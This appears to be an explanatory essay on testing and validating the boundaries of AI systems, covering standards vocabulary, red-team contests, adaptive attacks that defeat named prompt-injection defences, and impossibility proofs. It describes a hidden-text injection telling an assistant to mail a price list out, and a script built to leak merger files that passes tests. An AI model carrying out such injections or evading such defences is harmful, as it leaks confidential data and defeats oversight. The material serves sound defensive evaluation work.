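# Testing and validation in AI security: can an AI system be shown to keep within its set boundaries?

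## What is the difference between testing an AI system and validating it?

Companies increasingly let AI systems search their files, write to their customers and operate their software, and they set limits on what those systems may read, do or say. Security testing and validation both check whether the limits hold. Testers mostly look for failures by running the system on inputs meant to break it and recording what breaks. Validators start from a claim, such as that the system never shows employees files they have no right to see, and gather objective evidence that the claim is true of the system in use. Testing and validation share most of their techniques, and people use the terms so loosely that one firm's "validation report" can contain what another would sell as an attack simulation.

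Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers 10,000 employee requests a day from its internal documents. A boundary is a stated limit precise enough that someone could recognise a breach, and the company has set three: the assistant retrieves only documents that the person asking may read, sends e-mail only inside the company, and gives no legal advice. Crossing any of these boundaries is a violation. At this volume, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 requests causes about one violation a day, so a few successful trials are weak evidence that the assistant keeps within its boundaries.

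### What the standards mean by the words

Most of the official vocabulary comes from ISO 9000, the quality-management standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Electropedia, the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines *verification* as "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled". Its entry *validation* (2024), adapted from ISO 9000, also calls for objective evidence, but the evidence must confirm that the system meets "the requirements for a specific intended use or application". According to the notes to the entries, verification gives confidence that the builders built the system correctly, while validation gives confidence that they built the correct system.

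For the rule about documents, the specification might contain the line "the search component returns only files whose permission list includes the user". Checking the component against that line is verification. If the permission lists are out of date, a man who left the merger team in spring could still be on the list for the merger files. The component would then pass verification while letting him read files he should no longer see. The assistant should still fail validation in this office, because the company bought it to answer questions without spreading secrets.

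The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the same distinction for AI. Its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a future standard, adds that whoever validates a system must know the use case, the context and the organisation's own requirements, while verification requires only the specification. The developer of a model therefore can't validate the document assistant for a company whose files and staff it has never seen.

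In the scheme that NIST proposes, "evaluation" is the umbrella term, and verification and validation are evaluations with a particular goal. Testing is one of many methods for carrying out an evaluation, along with user interviews, inspections and document reviews. It uses a strictly specified, repeatable procedure to determine a measurable characteristic. A test can therefore be used to validate a system, to verify it, or just to find a weakness before someone else does.

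This vocabulary is not quite settled. In May 2026 ISO's *Quality management* (2026) replaced ISO's *Quality management systems* (2015), the edition behind the validation entry. The foreword to the new edition's final draft lists modified definitions among the changes, so anyone who wants these words in a contract should take them from the new text. In August 2026 NIST still listed its testing and validation standard as a draft outline. It also published a separate draft that month, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and asked for comments on how to define testing, evaluation, validation and verification. The American College of Radiology (ACR) told NIST that healthcare regulators may write "validation" where NIST and ISO would use "evaluation". Bank supervisors use the terms in their own way. In *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*,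 a framework for British government departments, "testing" means checking the whole system and "evaluation" means assessing the model inside it, which doesn't fit NIST's hierarchy.

The reason to keep method and purpose apart is that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, as the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed around 1970. Even after a thousand correct refusals, the assistant might give a confidential file to the wrong person on the next request, and one such leak would refute the claim that it never leaks. Trying every possible input would remove this limitation, but while that is feasible for a traffic light, it is impossible in practice for anything that accepts free text. NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit*, by a penetration tester at a security consultancy, describes a team that shipped a chatbot with a single rule, never to reveal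 its internal instructions. The team had loaded its test suite with known attack patterns and coverage looked fine, but two days after launch a user extracted the instructions with a variation the suite didn't contain. The anecdote names nobody, so it is weak evidence, but the failure it describes is unsurprising.

Testing alone can therefore validate only a weaker claim than "never", perhaps a limit on how often violations happen. Validating the claim that a system never breaks a rule requires other evidence, such as how the engineers built the part that enforces the rule.

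### The newer usage in security

Security writers often use "validation" in a narrower sense. An explainer from SC World, a cybersecurity trade outlet, opens with a scenario much like that of the document assistant, in which an agent meant for querying internal documentation returns classified files to people not authorized to see them. The vulnerability scan had gone well, and testers had confirmed that prompts with hostile instructions wouldn't make the model run malicious code or leak credentials. But nobody had checked whether the retrieval system enforced its access rules against queries written to get around them.

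SC World distinguishes vulnerability testing from "control boundary validation". A vulnerability tester checks whether anyone can make the system fail in ways that cause harm. A validator checks whether each control, meaning a mechanism meant to keep the system within a boundary, holds under the conditions its designers had in mind. Both may send the same hostile query, but they test different assertions and keep different records. The tester lists which attacks worked and which didn't, while the validator records whether each control enforced its limit.

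The two records can conflict. Suppose a tester logs in as a junior employee and tries to open the pay committee's notes, which that employee isn't allowed to read. This test has four possible outcomes.

| What happens | Did the attack succeed? | Did the retrieval control hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The search component withholds the notes | No | Yes |
| The search component returns the notes, and the model leaves them out of its answer | No | No |
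| The search component returns the notes, and the model repeats them | Yes | No |
| The search component withholds the notes, and the model pieces their contents together from files the employee may read | Yes | Yes |

If the search component returns the notes but the model doesn't mention them, a tester who looks only at the answer records a pass. The control has still failed, and the notes now stay secret only if the model leaves them out of every answer. SC World is rightly worried about this case, but its article gives less attention to the reverse, in which the assistant reconstructs the committee's decision from individually harmless files. Every control has then held, yet the employee still learns what everyone earns. Only someone looking for harm, rather than for a broken control, would notice.

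SC World accepts that most programmes need both kinds of work, but it distinguishes them differently from the standards. Checking a mechanism against its defined boundary means checking it against a stated requirement, which Electropedia classes as verification. Validation in the ISO sense would also ask whether the boundaries are right for the intended use. The security usage isn't simply a mistake, since Electropedia's note on validation refers to confidence in a system "in its operational environment", and whether a control holds among real employees and real files is at least partly a question about that environment. To accommodate both usages, validating an AI system could be defined as producing objective evidence that it meets the requirements of its intended use, one of which is that its boundaries hold in operation.

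The article also makes a strong claim for the method, that control validation "confirms the governance architecture actually works". But the evidence is still a finite set of hostile queries, and Dijkstra's limit applies to controls as much as to models. A better question helps testers decide where to look and what to record, but a run of passes still doesn't prove that the control works. The article also claims that most compliance frameworks require this kind of evidence, citing only one entry in one NIST catalogue of security controls.

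Vendors blur the distinction between testing and validation further. Cisco's *Validation* (2025) documents an "advanced automated testing service" that runs thousands of security tests against a model or application across a range of adversarial scenarios. The reports follow industry lists of known weaknesses and attack techniques. By SC World's account, this looks like vulnerability testing. By NIST's definitions, it is testing that might contribute to a validation if someone first specified the intended use and its requirements. The service may be good, but a director who hears that "the model has passed validation" should ask which claim about which system the tests supported.

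### Learned systems, and what there is to judge

Most of this would also apply to payroll software. The assistant is harder to check because its central part is a learned system, a program whose behaviour comes mainly from data. Engineers choose a structure with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training procedure changes the weights until the outputs fit the examples. No programmer writes down what the system should do in each situation, and nobody can point to the line of code that decides whether it will give legal advice.

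The assistant runs on a large language model, a system trained on text. Given a passage, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The surrounding software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the passage and runs the model again until the answer is complete. The same question may therefore get different answers. NVISO contrasts this with a function that calculates a discount, where a tester can write down in advance that an input of 100 must give 10. For "summarise the meeting notes", a tester can't specify one correct output, because three bullet points and two paragraphs can both be right. The tester has to check whether the answer stays within bounds, and those bounds have to be stated first.

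Randomness is the most visible source of variation but probably not the most troublesome. An operator can remove most of it by always taking the most likely token or by fixing the seed of the random number generator. NVISO recommends this for repeat runs of a test suite, but warns that the model can still break policy. Even a perfectly repeatable assistant would give the same bad answers to certain questions every time, and the tester still wouldn't know which questions those were. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft specification on verifying and validating AI systems, notes that such systems can behave inconsistently on unexpected input and become unstable when the input changes only slightly. A system's refusal of one wording of a request is therefore weak evidence that it will refuse another. The draft adds that results may also not carry over because software updates,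 improved algorithms or new data can change the system after deployment.

For these reasons, NIST expects AI evaluation to yield tendencies and likelihoods more often than definite measures. It also thinks some characteristics of systems based on language models probably cannot be established with complete certainty. That still leaves room for a good deal of evidence about them.

The evidence needs to be about the whole configured system, of which the model is only a part. That system also includes the company's standing instructions, the search component, the permission lists, the e-mail tool, any filters on inputs or outputs, the documents themselves and the office in which people use the assistant. Two companies might rent the same model but configure it differently. One filters documents by the user's permissions before the model receives anything. The other connects the model through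 an account that can open every file and uses the standing instructions to tell it to respect confidentiality. Any test of the model alone would give both companies the same score, although only the first has a real retrieval boundary.

This is why the ISO/IEC draft covers the AI components, the non-AI components and the interaction between them. NIST doubts that an AI system can be assessed by examining its parts one by one and adding up the results, as engineers do with conventional software. Models behave unpredictably enough that it is hard to reason about their effect on the software around them, and a component that works well in one setting may do worse in another, where people use it differently. Developers understand the model but seldom see how customers use it, and customers can't see inside it, so neither can do all the testing and validation alone. But a claim that boundaries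 hold in operation has to be about the configured system, since that is what operates.

### Prompt injection and red teaming

These systems are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material the model reads are meant to redirect it. This weakness matters for all three of the assistant's boundaries. Suppose a supplier sends a brochure containing white text on a white background that tells any assistant reading the file to find the current price list and mail it to a given address. An unsuspecting employee asks for a summary. The search component fetches the brochure, and the model receives the company's instructions, the employee's question and the supplier's hidden text as one continuous run of text. It may then treat the hidden text as a command.

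NVISO calls this the indirect form; in the direct form, a user types in the hostile prompt. Both work because a language model processes trusted and untrusted text as a single stream of tokens. It has nothing like the privilege levels that an operating system uses to separate an administrator from a guest, so it can't reliably tell an instruction from quoted text. Anyone who can get a document into the assistant's files can attack it, so validating the assistant takes more than testing what employees type.

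Red teaming is testing by people or programs who act as attackers. The term covers very different amounts of effort, from specialists who spend weeks on one system to a script that runs stock prompts overnight, and NIST criticizes some common uses of it in AI for conflicting with each other and with usage in other fields. A red team usually produces a list of attacks that worked. The same work can support validation if the company decides beforehand which boundary the attackers will target and what counts as crossing it, and if the attackers also record failed attempts. Without that record, nobody can tell how much the attackers tried if they report no successful attacks.

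### Limits on access, on action and on meaning

The assistant's three boundaries require quite different evidence, even though they look similar in writing, because recognising a violation requires something different for each.

"Retrieves only documents the user may read" is a limit on access, which governs what reaches the model. A program can check it by comparing the identifier of each retrieved file with the permissions of the person who asked. Two auditors with the same logs will count the same violations. The weak point is the permission data. SC World treats an independent check of identity and authorisation as a prerequisite for any test of retrieval, because a retrieval system cannot enforce limits that the identity controls have already got wrong, as in the case of the man who left the merger team.

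"Sends e-mail only inside the company" is a limit on action, meaning what the assistant may change in the world. A program can check this limit too, by reading the recipient's address. Whoever drafts the rule has to define "inside" carefully, because a contractor may have a company address, an internal mailing list may have outside subscribers, or a colleague may forward everything to a private account. Once the rule covers these cases, a program can apply it to every message.

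"Gives no legal advice" limits what the assistant's answers may mean, so no field in a log can show whether the assistant has complied. Suppose an employee asks about leaving the firm. If the assistant answers that the contract specifies three months' notice, it has reported what a document contains. If it answers that the employee could probably go sooner without owing anything, most people would call that legal advice. Two competent lawyers might well disagree about an answer between these, such as "clauses of this kind are often hard to enforce". The violation rate therefore depends on who does the judging, even if the assistant's behaviour stays the same. NIST lists the difficulty of turning some requirements into testable criteria among the limits of testing and validation.

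A company can narrow the gap by replacing "no legal advice" with a rule that is easier to check, such as that the assistant never tells employees what they are entitled to, or ought to do, under a law or a contract. It can also add worked examples and measure how often two judges agree. Until someone has done this work, "no legal advice" isn't a boundary by the strict definition. The company can then count violations, though they won't be quite what it was originally worried about.

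The kinds of boundary also interact. Suppose a manager asks the assistant to e-mail a summary of the pay committee's notes to the whole department. This breaks none of the assistant's limits, because the manager may read the notes, every recipient is inside the company, and the message contains no legal advice. But forty people learn something they were not supposed to know. A tester who checked each control against its stated boundary would correctly report no violation. The company needed a rule about who may receive what the assistant has read. To discover that the rule is missing, somebody has to ask what the company wanted the boundaries to achieve, which is validation in the older sense of the word.

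## What does a clean security test leave unproved?

Suppose the company with the document assistant hires a security firm, and after two weeks the firm reports that none of its attacks made the assistant cross a boundary. What the company has learned depends on what the firm attacked, how much its testers knew, how long they tried, what they would have counted as a success and what they wrote down. Two firms could differ widely on all of these and still report the same result.

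### What the testers agree to attack

In a penetration test, hired attackers try to break into a system under rules agreed with its owner. In *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026) say this is more disciplined than listing weaknesses, because the testers must show that an attacker with a stated level of access could actually use a weakness, and what harm would follow. Traditionally, they show this by obtaining something, such as a password, a database or an administrator's rights.

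An attacker may not need to steal a password or break into a server to penetrate an AI system. Allahbakhsh and colleagues describe an assistant that sorts alerts for a company's security staff. The attacker plants text in material that the assistant later retrieves. The assistant then rates a serious incident as minor, and no analyst hears about it. Allahbakhsh and colleagues propose that an AI system has been penetrated when an attacker gets it to behave in a way that defeats one of its stated purposes, provided that the testers have specified what such an attacker could realistically do.

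A test on this definition works backwards from the system's purpose. The testers write down the outcomes the system must preserve, identify which of its actions affect them, and list the channels through which an attacker could influence those actions. They then decide what would count as a failure, run attack scenarios (repeatedly, if the behaviour varies) and report the evidence. The objectives need to be specific enough to check, such as "The assistant never closes a high-severity incident without an analyst's confirmation" rather than "The assistant should be trustworthy".

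The proposal includes a worked example but no experiment, so it is unclear whether teams that follow it find more problems. Its definition also excludes failures that occur without an attacker, which a validator needs to consider. Suppose the assistant shows the pay committee's notes to a junior employee who innocently asked about holiday pay. Allahbakhsh and colleagues would class this as a model failure and probably leave it to quality assurance. The assistant has still crossed the company's boundary, and even a flawless penetration test wouldn't have been designed to find it.

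Scope also determines which channels the attackers may use. An advisory from SC World describes four failure patterns, the first of which is sending hostile prompts only through the chat box. Such a test covers neither the search component's permissions nor instructions hidden in retrieved documents. SC World recommends sending queries that request files the user isn't permitted to see, and checking that the system blocks each file before anything reaches the model.

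Testing only what users type into the chat apparently misses the easier way to attack an AI agent. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which nearly 2,000 people attacked AI agents in simulated workplaces over a month in spring 2025. Attacks through the chat succeeded 5.7% of the time, while instructions hidden in third-party data succeeded 27.1% of the time. For actions the agents' rules prohibited, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. The two kinds of attack covered slightly different mixes of scenarios, so the ratios between these rates are rough.

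### What the attackers know and how long they may try

Security engineers usually assume that an attacker knows how the defence works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) show how much that knowledge can help against a defence called MELON. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the second run makes the same tool calls, the instruction for them presumably came from the data rather than the user, and MELON raises an alarm. On one model, an automated attack that had no information about MELON got past it in 76% of cases. When the attacking program was given a description of the defence, it succeeded in 95%.

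Contests can also give attackers more knowledge than they would have in practice. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a contest they ran in late 2025, in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Participants saw the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew which harmful action they had to cause. A real attacker would first have to find these things out, so the organisers treat their success rates as a ceiling on how vulnerable the models are to attacks within a single turn. That seems too reassuring, because each rate is an average across all participants, and an expert would presumably do better than average.

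The attack budget is the limit on the attackers' effort, such as hours, money or the number of attempts. The spring 2025 contest offered $171,800 in prizes and drew about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 succeeded, and every model eventually failed on every behaviour the attackers targeted. Two testers with a fortnight have a far smaller budget, so they could find no attack even if many exist.

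Zou and colleagues also found that most agents violated their rules on nearly every tested behaviour within 10 to 100 queries. The queries came from a collection of 4,700 attacks that had already succeeded in the contest, so the figure applies to an attacker who can reuse other people's work, not to a newcomer. Such an attacker is realistic because successful attacks circulate, and many of these worked on models other than the one they were written for.

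### What counts as a success

Testers usually summarise results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. This rate depends on what they count as an attempt. After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues had 271,588 attempts. Participants submitted 67,634 of these for judging, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate is therefore 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues reasonably report the lower figure, but a reader comparing two products needs to know whether both vendors used the same denominator.

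The result depends just as much on how the test defines a successful attack. Dziemian and colleagues studied attacks that users don't notice, so in most scenarios an attack had to cause the harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those, so its published rate was 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest published rate, 0.5%, but it hid the action in only about a quarter of the cases where it took it, so it must have taken the action in about 2% of attempts. For the rule that the assistant sends e-mail only inside the company, the relevant figure is how often the assistant takes the harmful action, because a message to an outsider is a violation even if the assistant openly reports sending it.

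Nasr and colleagues warn that a model used as a judge can be as easy to fool as the model under attack. In one of their experiments, an automated attacker earned high scores by repeating a string many times, but those scores did not measure how well the defence worked. They therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand. In the spring 2025 contest, automated judges made the first decision and human experts were available for appeals.

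An auditor who repeats a test session may also get a different success rate, as Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) point out in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*. They add that the attacks must suit the application, since a banking chatbot's score on prompts unrelated to banking can mislead. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same models, many failed. So if a developer repairs a weakness and the old attack then fails once, that is poor evidence that the repair worked.

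### What goes into the report

The third failure pattern in SC World's advisory is that testers tend to organise their reports by type of attack. An auditor can read that the system passed on prompt injection, tool access and output filtering and still not know whether anyone tried to make the search component fetch a forbidden file. A report on the document assistant could list forty kinds of attack, all unsuccessful, even if no tester had tried to make it send e-mail outside the company.

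SC World recommends organizing the report by boundary, with the test cases, results and supporting evidence under each. It offers no data on how common the problem is, but this format takes little work and makes untested rules easier to notice. If the testers never tried the rule on legal advice, for example, its entry will be empty, which will probably prompt questions.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues say that each entry in a record of successful attacks should include at least the attacker's assumed access, the objective at stake, the channel and scenario, the system's behaviour, the number of trials and the exact configuration. A company needs the same details about unsuccessful attacks to learn anything from them. Allahbakhsh and colleagues also distinguish between confirmed penetrations, penetrations that work only in particular configurations, and cases in which an attacker influences the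 system without violating an objective. If testers observe no penetration, Allahbakhsh and colleagues allow only the conclusion that the scenarios tested didn't produce one under the stated assumptions.

### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates a defence

Many evaluations use a fixed set of attacks collected from earlier work, which makes them easy to run and repeat. A fixed set would be a sensible way to test whether software reads dates correctly, but attackers can study a defence and change their approach. The developers may also have built or trained the defence on very similar examples. An adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence, is a better test of what a determined opponent could do.

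Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 published defences in this way. Some defend against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get a model past its developer's restrictions. Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add protective wording to the prompt. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor put a separate detector before or after the model. MELON and Data Sentinel use a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

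In each adaptive attack, a person or a program repeatedly proposed hostile text, observed the defended system's response, and used the most promising results to write the next proposal. The main search program could query the system up to 800 times per scenario but seldom needed that many. Across pairings of model and defence, the median number of queries before a first success ranged from 13 to 110. The human attackers came from an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

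The table shows results for two of the models on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out simulated office tasks with tools such as e-mail. Each figure is the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded, first with the benchmark's standard attack text and then with the adaptive search.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
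|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The first row for GPT-5 Mini shows that, with no added defence, the model resisted the fixed attack every time, but the adaptive search succeeded in three scenarios out of four. Every product installed on this model also got a perfect score against the fixed attack, so that test couldn't have shown which products were worth buying.

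The defences outside the table did no better. The attack success rate for MetaSecAlign rose from 2% on the fixed benchmark to 96%, and the rates for RPO and Circuit Breakers reached 98% and 100% on a benchmark of harmful requests. The search program succeeded in 69% of 29 scenarios that human attackers also attempted, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario.

There are reasons not to read these numbers as forecasts for a deployed product. The search program could see how confident each detector was, which an outsider normally couldn't. Nasr and colleagues also deliberately used generous resources, because they wanted to know whether the defences could be beaten rather than how much effort it would take. PIGuard and GPT-5 Mini held up noticeably better than the rest. Nasr and colleagues expect that more resources would beat GPT-5 Mini as well, but they didn't test this. Installing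 PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

The paper also left out a class of defences in which the system fixes its plan of action before it reads any untrusted text. The attack would have been bound to fail against these defences in most of the selected scenarios, since hostile text can't change a plan that is already fixed. The results are therefore evidence against defences that depend on a model recognising or resisting hostile text, but they provide little evidence about controls that work in another way.

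Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that even a strong adaptive test can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Dijkstra's point about bugs applies here too, but in security an opponent is actively looking for them.

### Attack effort as a measure

If nearly every system can eventually be broken, it may be more useful to measure how much work that takes. In one task from the human contest, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro (in its reasoning mode) without MELON, and 0.4% succeeded with it. Attackers still got through, but the defence was useful because they needed many more tries. MELON didn't help everywhere, and one GPT-5 setting did slightly worse with it.

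The contest of late 2025 gives a similar impression on a larger scale. All 13 models failed at least sometimes, but participants found a successful attack on Claude Opus 4.5 for only 13 of 37 behaviours, compared with all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results can't establish a trend since the spring contest, in which every model failed on everything, because the later contest used new scenarios, had far fewer attempts, and had a concealment rule that made it harder for attacks to succeed.

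Dziemian and colleagues also found that, for every model, successes kept rising at a roughly steady rate as attempts increased, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks. When the researchers tried the attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 on the other models, between 44% and 81% worked on each. An attacker can therefore develop a method on one system and use it on another, and finding the first attack may take far more effort than reusing it against a second company's model.

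These models date from 2025. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the contest ran again several times up to August 2026, and its host, Gray Swan, has since opened a three-week bounty for attacks on production agent software. The bounty should test configured systems more closely, since the earlier contests mostly used simulated tools.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures effort directly by timing how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to comply with harmful requests across many topics. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives a fortyfold increase in that time for biological misuse between two models released six months apart. The institute notes that the improvement holds only for certain models and kinds of request. Its experts found a universal jailbreak in every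 system they tested.

A company can use the same measure but shouldn't assume the same number, because persuading a chatbot to discuss pathogens is a different task from getting a document assistant to leak merger files. It should also ask for the time in hours, not only the ratio, since forty times five minutes is still less than half a working day.

Estimates of how much effort an attack takes also go out of date. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once a program can do what used to take an expert many hours, the old estimate no longer describes the effort an attack requires, even if the defended system hasn't changed.

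### What a test result can support

A security test is most conclusive when an attack succeeds. If the claim is that the assistant never sends e-mail outside the company, one such message in the ordinary configuration refutes it without any statistics. The successful attack also gives engineers a specific problem to fix. It is weaker evidence against a claim that violations are rare, and it may be no evidence at all if the testers had to switch off a control that is always on in real use.

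An unsuccessful attack supports a claim about the attackers' cost, provided that the report gives enough detail. For the e-mail rule, a good statement might read:

> In March 2026 four testers, each with at least three years' experience of attacking language-model applications, spent 40 hours each trying to make release 4.2 of the assistant send e-mail outside the company. They knew the assistant's standing instructions and the design of the recipient check, could plant documents in the shared files, and saw every tool call. All four succeeded within a day when the check was off. They made 3,100 attempts with it on, and the mail log contains no message to an outside address from those attempts.

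Testing with the check switched off matters because it can show that the testers were skilled enough to break the unprotected system. Nasr and colleagues made this comparison in their human contest by running each challenge with and without the defence. On one travel task, attackers succeeded against GPT-5 0.0% of the time, both with the Protect AI detector and without it. Because the attacks also failed without the detector, this result can't show whether it was excellent or useless.

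The company could reasonably conclude from the statement above that a single attacker with similar skill, knowledge and access would probably need more than a few hours to get a message out of release 4.2, assuming that the assistant behaves in use as it did under test. It shouldn't conclude from the 160 hours of testing that an attack takes 160 hours. Four people working for a week each aren't equivalent to one person working for a month, because much of a persistent attacker's progress comes late. In the contest of late 2025, successes against several models started to come faster between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because participants had found a reusable method. A test that ended after 3,100 attempts would have missed this increase.

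The 3,100 failed attempts also don't show that the assistant's violation rate is below one in 3,100. The testers chose their attempts and learned from each one, so the attempts were not a random sample and don't represent the 10,000 requests that employees send on an ordinary day. Estimating how often the assistant crosses the boundary in normal use requires a different kind of trial.

Whether the test has shown that a breach takes enough effort depends on what the boundary protects. Forty hours of skilled work would probably deter a colleague who is curious about the pay committee's notes, but a rival bidder who wants the merger files would consider it a small effort.

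## Do the mathematical impossibility results rule validation out?

A company that wants protection against more than 40 hours of an attacker's work might ask for a proof that no attack will ever succeed. Several recent mathematical papers argue that such a proof is impossible. The best known is by a scientist at NIST, but its main conclusion doesn't follow from its proof. Some of the others have stronger arguments, but they mostly concern a harder problem than the one the company has.

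### Vassilev's proof

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), published in May in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, applies a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel to guardrails, the filters and rules that block unacceptable prompts. Vassilev says in NIST's announcement of the result that "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts".

Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent, finite set of rules for proving statements about arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Vassilev uses Gregory Chaitin's later version, which concerns how far a text can be compressed. A short program can print the word "please" ten thousand times, but a text without a pattern needs a program about as long as itself. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, summarise Chaitin's theorem as limiting any formal system's ability to prove how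 incompressible a text is, once the text exceeds a certain length.

Vassilev (2025), a preprint, gives the argument in full. It starts with a checker C(T, p), a program that returns 1 only if the statement T is true and p is a proof of T that the checker can verify. Γ is the set of prompts that the organisation running the AI system blocks as unacceptable under its policy. Γ is infinite, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by adding harmless words. For a prompt x in Γ and a number n, let T be the statement that every program that outputs x is longer than n bits. The proof has four steps.

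1. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since Γ is infinite, T is true for infinitely many blocked prompts.
2. Write a search program that goes through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, shortest first, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of T.
3. The search program is short, because n is the only part of it that grows, and writing n down takes about log₂ n bits. If n is 1,000,000, that is 20 bits. If the rest of the program takes 100,000 bits, the whole is about a tenth of n.
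4. Suppose the search outputs a prompt x. Then a program shorter than n bits has output x, so T is false, although the checker accepted a proof of it. A correct checker never does this, so the search never outputs anything. T is therefore true of infinitely many blocked prompts, and the checker can't confirm it for any of them.

### Why the conclusion doesn't follow

Up to this point, the argument applies Chaitin's theorem to blocked prompts, and it works. But it doesn't support Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. T is a statement about how short a program can output x, not about whether x breaks the policy or whether the model would answer it. A guardrail can block x without determining how compressible it is, and the policy already blocks x because x comes from Γ.

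A filter that refuses every message containing the word "salary" blocks infinitely many messages, so the theorem applies to it. For some of those messages, no checker can confirm how incompressible they are, but the filter still stops them all. A guardrail that refuses all messages also meets the theorem's conditions, and it lets no harmful prompt through, so the claim about finite sets of guardrails is false as worded. Vassilev presumably has useful systems in mind, which must answer most of what people ask, but his proof does not require a guardrail to let any message through.

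A second version of the theorem covers real models, which limit prompt length. The set of blocked prompts is then finite, and programs of n bits or fewer may be able to output all of them, which would make T false for every blocked prompt. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker never confirms T. But the theorem was meant to show that there is a truth the checker can't confirm, and here T is false, so a correct checker shouldn't confirm it. T is always false for every blocked prompt when n is large enough, because a program that prints the longest prompt is only slightly longer than the prompt.

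Nobody seems to have published a reply that works through the proof. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) repeats the claim without examining it.

NIST concludes that organisations should treat security as ongoing work rather than a one-time task. It recommends that red teams search constantly for new adversarial prompts, that developers update the guardrails in response, and that organisations prepare to limit the damage from successful attacks and recover quickly. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. This is good advice, but the attack contests of 2025, in which every model failed at least sometimes, support it better than the theorem does.

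*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) requires a guard to block every forbidden output and also to pass every permitted one, which Vassilev does not require. If a model can produce any text at all, such a guard exists exactly when the policy is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always determine in finite time whether a given output breaks it. A list of banned phrases is decidable. A rule against programs that would do harm when run is undecidable in its idealised form, and a guard that blocks everything forbidden by an undecidable policy must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. Amer and colleagues point out that this sets no minimum on the average error rate. The wrongly blocked outputs could all be so unusual that no employee would ever need them.

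### Programs that no gatekeeper can clear

The proof that some policies are undecidable builds on Alan Turing's halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop. Suppose a predictor always answered this question correctly. A programmer could then write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and does the opposite, looping forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if the prediction is "loops". The predictor would be wrong about this program, so no perfect predictor exists. Rice's theorem extends the result to other properties of what programs compute. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

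*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) applies both results to AI agents that write and run code. Such an agent's next action can depend on whether a program it started ever finishes, so no algorithm can predict, for every agent and input, whether the agent will run something dangerous.

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) asks what evidence remains possible. In his setting, an AI assistant submits programs, and a gatekeeper reads each one and decides whether it may run. The gatekeeper's rules must be checkable, meaning that each verdict comes with finite evidence that a machine can verify.

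Suppose the document assistant can now write scripts, for instance to add up spreadsheet columns, and the company forbids scripts from ever sending mail to outsiders. Watching a script until it sends such a message confirms a violation, but it is harder to confirm that a script will never send one. For example, a script could work through the even numbers from 4 upwards and mail the merger files to a rival if it ever finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Nobody has proved it, and the script is harmless if and only if it is true. Pérez-Acle ran a program of this kind, and it passed every test of up to a million steps.

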